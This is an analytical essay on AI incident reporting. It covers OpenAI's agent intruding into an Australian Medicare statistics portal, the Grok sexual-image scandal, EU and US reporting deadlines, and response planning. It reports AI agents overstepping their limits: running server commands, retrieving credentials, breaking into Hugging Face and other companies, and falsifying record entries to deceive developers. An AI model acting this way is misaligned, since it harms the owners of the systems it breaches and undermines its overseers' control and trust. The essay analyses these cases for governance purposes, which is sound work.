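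### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent reached non-public files without permission. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, such as spending data, and that Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. OpenAI also says the agent did not access individual medical records. Nobody independent has confirmed this.

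People disagree about whether the agent had to get past any barrier. Albanese said the agent found a way around repeated refusals. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an entrance that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the same publication that it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Three days later, OpenAI said in a fuller account that the model had run commands on the server and retrieved credentials. An open entrance to some statistics does not easily explain those actions. As of late September, neither side had released the agent's logs, which might settle the matter.

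The accounts also differ on what the agent left behind. OpenAI's email mentioned a small test file, its later statement mentioned "files", and Albanese spoke of data written to a government database. The archived code suggests that some of the files may have been chart images, which the portal creates whenever anyone asks for a chart.

OpenAI contradicted itself on a more important point, the model's access to credentials. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence of such access, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia would have had good reason to replace its credentials immediately if the email had reported the access.

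### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department about the activity on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the AIHW on 24 September. OpenAI told the AIHW last because the activity there seemed consistent with public access and so fell below its threshold for disclosure, which it has not published. Its agents had also tried and failed to get past the AIHW's access controls, so the threshold apparently did not cover unsuccessful attempts.

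The extra four weeks did not produce an accurate account, since the email was wrong or out of date about the credentials. OpenAI was also trying to finish the investigation without the organisation that held the server's records. Wanting a complete account is still understandable when a company is reviewing billions of runs and some apparent intrusions will turn out to be ordinary browsing.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company admitted botching its handling of the incident. OpenAI promised a taskforce of local experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The government set up its own taskforce,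 and Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Other developers have been slow too. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. If they had believed it, detectives might have spent those two months on a false lead, and only Anthropic could have corrected them.

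Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. This delay in telling the public was less serious than a delay in telling the three companies would have been.

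### The legal clocks

No U.S. federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test. State laws and the EU's AI Act impose duties that cover some of these events.

| Rule | Whom to tell | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State emergency office; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a "critical safety incident" |
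| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially the same kind of incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | The AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the company's model was involved |
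| EU data protection law (GDPR) | National data protection authority | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data that may put people at risk |

The code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act. Its reporting deadlines, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, are 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. All but the 5-day deadline, which the code adds, match those the Act sets elsewhere. The first report may have gaps as long as the company records what is missing.

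The American deadlines are strict but seldom apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer.

In July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything, they doubted that the Hugging Face intrusion met all the conditions of that fourth category. In August Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified entries in their records, which strengthens the evidence of deception. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet is still a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the intrusion injured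 nobody and did far less damage than the laws require for a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until it has investigated. A report that depends on those answers will come late or never. The report consists of little more than a date and a short summary, so requiring it more often would add little work for companies.

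### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a "serious incident"?

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face intrusion arguably falls outside this list. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

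The code of practice supports reporting, because it sets a separate deadline for cyberattacks, and the Commission's guidance also treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the code is voluntary and the guidance is not binding, so neither can add a category that a court finds the Act leaves out. Someone could also argue that the intrusion seriously harmed property, since Hugging Face had to rebuild machines. That argument would be weaker for an agent that only read files, as in most of the Medicare case.

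Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies enough legal certainty. The exemption is hard to apply to what happened in July because only one of the two models was already on sale. A broad reading might exempt most of the intruders but not the rest.

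OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. If the code's five-day limit applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's, to 25 July. The takeover of OpenAI's package service two weeks earlier would not have started the five-day period while OpenAI regarded it as an internal security problem.

OpenAI did not formally report an episode involving RubyGems, an online library of software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with the company. Independent researchers had revealed the episode a week earlier, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a newly found flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch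 public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

OpenAI may have had nothing to report if its account is right. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but perhaps without causing the serious harm that the Act requires. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company interprets "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which the wording of the Act allows.

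On 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, MLex reports. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta add that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. That inquiry was probably preliminary, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

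The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets it ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines and cannot keep a model off the European market, while The Next Web reported in August that the EU can restrict market access. Both accounts are partly right, since the Commission can request a restriction but can enforce it only with a fine.

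### One invented incident on several clocks

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer runs an agent that compares clinics' prices for a French insurance broker. All the laws in the table above apply to the developer, which has also signed the EU code.

| Date | What comes to light | Classification | Clock that starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The agent has quoted wrong prices for a Belgian clinic | Model error | None | None |
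| Wednesday 3 March | The agent took its figures from a private part of the clinic's booking system | Intrusion | EU code, 5 days, for the developer | Monday 8 March |
| Thursday 4 March | The developer tells the clinic | Intrusion | None, while the clinic checks its records | None |
| Saturday 6 March, 10 a.m. | The clinic finds that the agent copied 3,000 patients' appointments, and tells the developer | Data breach | GDPR, 72 hours, for the clinic | Tuesday 9 March, 10 a.m. |
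| The same day | The copying may have infringed patients' fundamental rights | Data breach | EU code, 15 days, for the developer | Sunday 21 March |

The five-day period starts only if the developer judges the breach serious. On Wednesday it knows of one clinic and no stolen records, so it could reasonably decide that the breach is minor, and would then have to reconsider on Saturday. If it reports by Monday, it can update that report with the news about the patients instead of filing a new one. The developer might also have duties of its own under data protection law, because its agent now holds copies of the appointments.

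The reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois never start to run, because nobody has been hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. If the agent had hidden where it got the prices, that might count as deception, but few people would regard clinic prices as evidence that a catastrophe was coming.

None of the fixed deadlines in the table requires the developer to tell the clinic. If the developer had waited 29 days after discovering the intrusion, as OpenAI did in Australia, the clinic would have heard on 1 April. If the clinic had still taken two days to check its records, its 72-hour period would have begun on 3 April, four weeks later than it did. The developer could have met its own five-day deadline in the meantime, while the patients still knew nothing about the intrusion.

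Nearly every reporting deadline also depends on when someone learns a fact. If no engineer had read the logs on Wednesday, the company would still be treating the incident as a model error with nothing to report. A company that rarely checks its systems is therefore unlikely to miss a deadline. Legislators could count the deadline from when a developer should have known, but a regulator would then have to prove what a careful company would have noticed.

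### The case for provisional notice

A provisional notice is a short first warning that states what the sender knows, what it only suspects, and when it will write again. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for cases where fast reporting would interfere with the response, with the company sending a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the event. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires many hospitals, power companies and others to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report, in most cases about a month after that.

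OpenAI could have written to Services Australia on 13 August that a test agent had reached non-public parts of the statistics portal on the morning of 19 June, that it did not yet know what the agent had taken, and that the agency should save its logs from that morning. If the portal had kept its logs for 60 days, that message would have arrived five days before the logs from 19 June were deleted, and the email of 10 September would have arrived more than three weeks after.

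Too many warnings could be as bad as too few. Services Australia needed four days to deal with one email, and a developer that reviews billions of runs will find many oddities. The rule for acting on an uncertain diagnosis gives a rough threshold for sending a warning. If checking a warning costs an agency €4,000, and learning of a real intrusion a month late costs it €100,000, a warning is worth sending once the chance of an intrusion passes 4%. The chance would be well below that if an agent merely loaded a public page too often. It might not be if an agent tried and failed to get past access controls, as at the AIHW, because another attempt could have succeeded unnoticed.

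Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, are a harder test of early notice. Security researchers found them while auditing PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and reported them privately. This was not an AI incident, since no AI system had caused harm or broken its limits. The project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web. But word had leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would find the flaws first. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

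The leak shows what can go wrong when a warning reaches everyone before a fix exists. Site owners could not repair their software, so the cautious ones made their sites harder to use, and attackers learned that there was something worth looking for. Each additional person who receives early notice makes a leak more likely, and notifying everyone affected by this flaw would have meant notifying most of the web.

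At least at first, the damage was smaller than people had feared. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. The precautions and the quick release of fixes may have prevented it, or the leak may have contained too little detail to help attackers, though five days is a short time to judge by.

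The PHP case is a strong argument against publicly disclosing a flaw before it is repaired, but a much weaker one against early private notice. The PHP developers, who could repair the software, heard first. OpenAI had good reason not to publish details of the portal's weakness in August, when someone else might have used it, but that was no reason to withhold them from Services Australia, the agency that could fix it. The tabled messages show that in September government staff had a similar worry, that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

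An early notice also has to be easy to correct. When the European Commission withdrew its public alert about Spanish cucumbers, the growers' customers did not automatically return. A private notice does less harm when it is wrong, but the recipient may still rely on it. The first notice to Services Australia stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, and an agency that believes its credentials are safe has little reason to replace them. The sender should mark each statement as known or suspected, and phone the recipient when one of them changes.

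## Incidents that fall under several countries' laws

When OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, it knew which government to contact. But a product used worldwide can do harm in dozens of countries in the same week, each with its own laws and regulators. This happened in January 2026 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and also available on his social network, X.

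### How a moderation problem became a criminal case

In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short request, and Grok would post a version that showed the person, sometimes a child, undressed or in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated that figure from a sample and counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, so the true number could be lower, and courts might not class every image as illegal.

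X first treated the matter as user misconduct, and warned that it would deal with anyone who asked Grok for illegal content as if they had uploaded it. xAI still takes this view of at least some cases. In July 2026 it sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). If users are the cause, a company can respond by deleting posts and closing accounts. But most authorities thought the companies had partly caused the problem, and asked why Grok made the pictures at all.

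Two French members of parliament complained to prosecutors on 2 January. ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported the same day that Paris prosecutors had added the complaint to an existing criminal investigation of X. Also on 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about unlawful images. Within four weeks, authorities in several other countries had opened their own cases.

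| Authority | First formal step (2026) | What it treated the matter as | What it wanted | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January | Crime, including suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images | Evidence, and interviews with X's leaders | Investigating judges have led the case since May |
| European Commission | 8 January, with a formal investigation from 26 January | A platform's failure to assess risks | Preserved documents, then a risk assessment of Grok within X | Open, with no decision |
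| Indonesia's communications ministry | 10 January | A threat to women and children | Better safeguards before Grok could return | Lifted its block on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia's communications commission | 11 January | Harmful online content | Better safeguards before Grok could return | Lifted its block on 23 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | A platform's failure to protect users | An account of X's safeguards, then documents | Open, with no decision |
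| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Companies' deliberate neglect of safety | Court judgments against SpaceX and X | Newly filed |

The harm increased greatly during January but changed little in kind. The number of responsible bodies and relevant laws also grew quickly. Other authorities soon raised further questions about the same images. On 3 February, the UK's Information Commissioner began investigating whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully.

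Fortune (2026) reported that French prosecutors had written to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They suggested that someone might have deliberately stirred up the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. This is only a suspicion, but if it proved right, the cause would change from carelessness to intent, and financial regulators would also have a case.

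### What X changed, and for whom

On 9 January, X made its first change, limiting public image generation to paying users. France's ambassador for AI, Clara Chappaz, called this a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). A subscription gives a company a name and card number it can use to trace a user, but it doesn't help the person in the picture.

On 14 January X announced a broader change. It said that nobody, paying or not, could now use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also said it would stop users from creating such images in places where the law forbids them, so part of the protection depended on where the user was. Ofcom, which had given X until 9 January to explain itself, welcomed the change but kept its investigation open (Ofcom, 2026).

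After the changes, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's own platform.

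Grok's separate app exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. When someone makes an image in a private exchange with a chatbot that doesn't search the web, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can receive it. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, even though the same model could make the same images on X, where Ofcom did have power to act.

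### Why the first to act was not the most powerful

Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok quickly because a block requires little proof and no help from the company. But a block does not change the model, so it does not stop someone in another country from using Grok to alter an Indonesian woman's photograph.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block access to it. First it has to gather evidence, publish a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content to finish sooner. It dropped the part on children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. According to Digital Policy Alert,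 Ofcom had announced in February that it would test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices.

The European Commission represents a larger market and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. The EU has also settled in advance who leads in such cases. Without that rule, 27 national regulators might each have opened their own. The Paypers reports that the Irish media regulator is supporting the Commission's investigation because X's European headquarters is in Ireland.

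American authorities have the most direct power over xAI, since its offices, most of its staff and Musk are in the United States. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated summary of a WIRED article. They sued SpaceX because it had bought xAI in February and taken on responsibility for Grok.

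Nobody outside the company can tell which authority caused the change of 14 January. It came within five days of two national blocks and a British investigation, and on the same day as California's investigation. A weak regulator that acts early may achieve a lot if it prompts stronger ones to follow.

### When demands conflict

Most of the demands on X were different but compatible. Ofcom states that British law does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see, so X can follow a strict rule in Britain and a looser one elsewhere. Setting limits by country lets a company obey every country's rules at once. This works well for a picture that is illegal to view in one country, but badly when the victim and the user live in different countries or when an agent can reach computers anywhere.

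France and the United States came into direct conflict. French police, with Europol, searched X's Paris office on 3 February, and prosecutors summoned Musk to an interview on 20 April, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Three days before the interview, the US Justice Department said in a letter that it would not help. It said France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square" in a way that conflicted with the US Constitution's protection of free speech, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

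Musk did not attend. Lawfare contrasts this with the case of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024 when he landed near Paris. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American with his government's support.

The case can continue without Musk's cooperation. Investigating judges took over in May, and if Musk ignores a new summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). At the end of August, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for that step in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

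The letter's free speech argument applies much better to the older part of the French case, which concerns whether X manipulated its algorithms, than to the part about child abuse images, which are illegal in both countries. The French prosecutors had combined the two in one investigation. Separate requests for help with each part might have had a better chance, though the Justice Department may have been objecting to any French prosecution of Musk.

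Demands can also conflict inside a company. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, while regulators wanted illegal images removed immediately. A company can do both by removing an image from view and keeping a restricted record for investigators, but staff who think they are only moderating content may delete the image entirely. Virginia and Oregon allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 90% of them were too incomplete for the centre to act on. If so, xAI was meeting a reporting duty without giving child-protection officers the information they needed.

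### Deciding when an incident is international

Nobody coordinated the early response to Grok across borders. A proposal from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, would help officials decide when an incident needs a joint response. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight checks, which officials would apply in order:

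1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scheme, as military uses are?
3. Does it meet an immediate trigger, such as help with a biological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Should officials judge it alone or as part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. If it is below the threshold, do countries still need to work together to contain its spread?
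7. Does any irreversible harm have consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, escalation begins before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado argue that a developer whose weights have been stolen will probably never see what the thief does with them, so escalating only after proof of harm will usually be too late.

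The fourth check deals with patterns of small incidents. Suppose an app that examines photographs of moles starts to miss skin cancers after an update, and doctors in each of 20 countries report three cases. Three missed cancers might not seem unusual to any one health ministry, but 60 with the same cause would be a serious incident. To notice the pattern, someone has to combine the reports, which requires countries to describe cases in the same way and share them.

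The Grok case would probably have passed the fourth and fifth checks, because the images all came from one chatbot and officials could have judged their harm together. It is harder to say when anyone outside X could have known this. The best public estimate of the total came on 22 January, after X had changed Grok twice, and each police force saw only the complaints it received. Officials could have used the rate of new images as an early signal, but only X had a complete count, and it had an interest in treating the images as separate acts by separate users.

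The correct answer to the third check in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was yes, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But OpenAI's responders took the events of 5 July for a software flaw, so they would probably have answered no. They might still have sent an alert under the eighth check, since the flaw was in a product that other companies used. They knew enough to answer yes to the third check by 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. Even then, an international alert might have led Australia to look for OpenAI's agents in its own systems in July instead of September.

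The proposal is therefore most useful when someone has the right facts but doesn't know whether they justify contacting another country. It cannot make up for a wrong diagnosis. Gomez and Machado acknowledge the related limit that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism. Officials can also use their test to decide when to escalate, but no international body is yet responsible for receiving their reports.

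### Safety policies that cover one hazard at a time

A developer must notice a mixed case before escalating it, and some critics doubt that developers' safety policies equip them to notice one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's policy also covered harmful manipulation. For each hazard, the developer sets a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and specialists test whether the model has reached it.

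The objection is that incidents can cross these divisions. A model might be slightly below the thresholds for both cyberattacks and acting without permission, yet be dangerous because it does some of each. The specialists in each hazard would see an acceptable result in their own area. If an incident then moved from one hazard to the other, the policy would not specify who should take it over.

In the case of the Grok images, neither xAI's risk policy nor X's risk reports assessed what would happen when a chatbot that could make them was connected to a network that could spread them. xAI's policy, from August 2025, concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as weapons, and on loss of control. X, as a large platform, had to assess risks to the public under EU law, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse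 images as a "low risk item". Both companies had rules against such material.

It makes sense to divide the work by hazard, because a biologist and a security engineer need different tests and a single threshold for "danger" would be too vague to use. These policies also deal mainly with whether a model is safe to release, and companies have separate procedures for incidents. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's August 2026 rule that safety, security and research staff examine a serious alarm together partly answers the criticism, since specialists can test separately as long as they meet when something goes wrong.

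### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law, in force since 2007 and revised in 2024, sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security, but applies the same phases to all of them. The national emergency plan, which the government revised in February 2025, mentions AI security.

| Phase | General task | What it could mean for an AI incident |
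|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Find risks, write plans, hold drills | Test models, and agree who can suspend a service |
| Monitoring and warning | Collect signs of trouble and issue one of four colour-coded warnings | Combine reports from developers, users and network monitors |
| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and help those affected | Suspend a model, preserve its logs, warn its users |
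| Recovery | Restore normal life and investigate the causes | Repair damaged records, compensate victims, set conditions for restarting |

If an incident turns out to be of a different kind, officials can stay in the same phase while they bring in another ministry. Under the law, China's county governments normally respond first to an emergency. If a county government can't control it, a higher government takes over. If the emergency involves two regions, the government above them both is responsible.

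That rule would have been very useful in the Grok case, but countries have no government above them. Even within China, a chain of command works only if local officials report bad news upwards. Officials concealed cases in the SARS outbreak of 2003, which began under older rules. There is also little public evidence of how well the phases work for AI incidents, because China has not published a detailed account of a large one handled using them.

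### How ready 24 countries are

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, compares how ready 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. It draws on public information up to 31 August 2026 and uses 22 indicators in six groups, including institutions, technical safety and accountability.

Most of the 24 countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation, the group closest to coordination between agencies. They did worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of the ability to limit what a deployed model may do, and of oversight of data, suppliers and openly available models. The team found especially clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and cross-border information exchange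 and exercises.

Many governments therefore seem to have given someone responsibility for AI without giving them a practised way to handle an emergency. The method probably exaggerates this problem somewhat, because a country with secret emergency plans looks the same as one with none. It may also overrate some countries, since a published plan can be useless if nobody has rehearsed it. The comparison predates the incident guide that US agencies published in October.

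The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the study. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, but the writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions. The team avoided ranking countries, which reduces the risk of national bias but makes it harder to learn from the best-prepared countries.

### What three earlier crises can teach

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that a disaster might finally make governments cooperate. In their view, rivalry between the United States and China and companies' control of the technology make strong international rules almost impossible for now. A crisis could briefly remove the resistance, and governments that had prepared would shape what followed. They examine three earlier crises for lessons.

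Wilkinson and colleagues use the financial crisis of 2007–08 as their example of successful reform after a crisis. It led to the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system, and to the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital. They conclude that such reform works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. This fits the history, since bank supervisors had met in Basel since 1974 and the new board grew out of a forum founded in 1999. For AI, they want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, with agreed conditions for using it.

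WannaCry was ransomware that spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. The attack first looked like ordinary crime, became a health emergency when English hospitals had to cancel appointments, and became a diplomatic matter when the United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with strengthening national cyber authorities and helping to clarify what states may not do online. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre the year before, so WannaCry may have strengthened it but did not prompt its creation.

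Wilkinson and colleagues call the global response to COVID-19 disjointed. Yet the World Health Organization had long existed, and its members had a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for weeks and then competed for masks. Having an institution in place is evidently not enough if its members can ignore it, which weakens the lesson from the banks.

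Three cases can illustrate these ideas but not prove them. Wilkinson and colleagues chose well-known crises already associated with reform or its failure and did not compare them with crises that changed little, so the cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to better rules. The three also differ in many ways besides their institutions. Banks everywhere were losing money in 2008, which gave governments a shared interest. An AI incident might instead hurt one country while the developer's home country gained from the technology.

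After the outcry over Grok, the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Eleven months is fast for legislation, but the EU already had a law to amend and a common legislature to amend it, and few politicians would defend the harm. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

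### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement on AI without waiting for a disaster. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

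The part on disclosure would add the most to incident response. Existing legal duties in the EU and a few American states mostly require companies to tell their own authorities, and none requires one government to warn another when an AI incident spreads. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, the United States and the EU, so a common duty to disclose would cover most of the authorities in the Grok case, though not Malaysia's, since Malaysia is not a member.

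The G20 works by consensus and cannot force members to keep their promises. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, so a text that every member accepts may be rather general. The subjects announced so far also do not include who would lead a joint response or how countries would practise one, although Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the lack of cross-border exercises was among the clearest gaps.

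If the compact counted only cases where agents escape human control as incidents, it would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not Grok, which did what its users asked. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries to promise disclosure before its own law requires it.

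## Writing a response plan that allows for reclassification

Even if the G20 countries promise to tell one another about AI incidents, each developer, hospital and agency still has to decide what its own staff will do during one, and most write this down in a response plan. Many plans sort incidents by type, with separate procedures and leaders for a data leak, a cyberattack or a faulty product. A plan can instead start from tasks, naming the people who will stop the harm, keep the evidence and warn those affected, whatever the incident turns out to be. The type then determines only which specialists join them.

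Emergency managers have worked roughly this way for decades and call it all-hazards planning. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency advises local governments to write a basic plan with annexes for functions such as warning and evacuation, then add annexes for particular hazards. A flood and a chemical spill need different experts, but both require someone to open shelters.

### The argument for planning by task

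1. In the first hours, responders often do not know the type of an incident, or are wrong about it.
2. If a plan assigns work by type, a wrong or missing type delays the work or sends it to the wrong people.
3. Some tasks are necessary whatever the type, mainly containing the harm, preserving evidence and warning those affected.
4. A plan should therefore assign those tasks directly and use the type only to decide what to add.

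The cases of New York's virus, Germany's sprouts and OpenAI's "software flaw" all support the first premise. But they are well known partly because the first label was wrong, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. CrowdStrike, for example, correctly identified its faulty update early on. Hermann and Dayton's cases are a somewhat better guide, since policymakers were often unsure what kind of crisis they faced. Those crises were severe, though, and the failed updates a company handles in an ordinary week are probably much easier to classify. Still, naming a few people in advance takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if wrong labels are uncommon.

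The second premise is true only when different types call for different actions. Services Australia lost several days by treating an intrusion as a vulnerability, but in New York the same spraying was right for both viruses. A correct label can also save time, because a security team that recognises ransomware knows it should disconnect the backups at once. A plan without types would lose that benefit. Procedures for each type are worth keeping, as long as nobody has to choose one before starting the tasks that all types share.

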